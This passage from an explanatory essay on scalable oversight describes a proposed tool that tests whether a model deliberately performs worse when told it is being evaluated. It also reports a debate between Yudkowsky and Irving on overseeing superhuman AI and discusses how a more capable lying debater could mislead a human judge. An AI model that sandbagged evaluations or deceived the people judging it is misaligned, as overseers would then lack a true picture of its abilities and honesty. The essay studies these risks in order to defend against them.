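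*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes an assistant that would produce such evidence by turning a question about a model into a short program that a person can run. For example, to test whether a model deliberately does worse when it is being evaluated, the program gives the model the same tasks with and without a label announcing a safety test. A second model rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the answers without the label score more than 1.5 points higher on average. The person has to think of the question, decide whether this difference is what they meant by it, and decide whether to trust the ratings, but doesn't have to understand the model's activations.

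### Whether people can referee far more capable arguers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, debated scalable oversight with Geoffrey Irving at a conference in August 2026 (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving helped to invent AI debate and is now chief scientist at Resolution. They began by taking turns to state beliefs, and the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not achieve "superalignment", the alignment of AI far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

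Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so it could be true even if a sound method existed, because developers might not use the method properly. ARC's examples suggest a more specific reason for pessimism. Suppose one debater tells the vault's owner about Rowhammer, and the other replies that no textbook mentions such an effect and that each read is harmless. Before 2014, both parts of that reply could have been true. An owner deciding from the transcript alone would have good reason to side with the liar. A more capable liar could also search for the facts that sound most absurd to people.

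However, a gap in ability doesn't by itself stop the judge from verifying a claim, just as colour-blindness didn't stop the person with the two balls. The honest debater is also more capable than the judge, and can look for the simplest experiment that would settle the matter. The owner who can test a chip can see that a bit has changed without knowing anything about transistors. Christiano and colleagues, who constructed the counterexamples, wrote that there wasn't yet much reason to think they faced an insurmountable obstacle.

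The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often a claim that rests on an unfamiliar concept leads to something a person can test. A debate is more likely to end in the right verdict if the judge may run experiments as well as read. Researchers can study this by choosing judges who lack a concept the researchers have, such as people who have never heard of Rowhammer. They can't do the same for concepts that no person has yet, because nobody could tell which verdicts were right.
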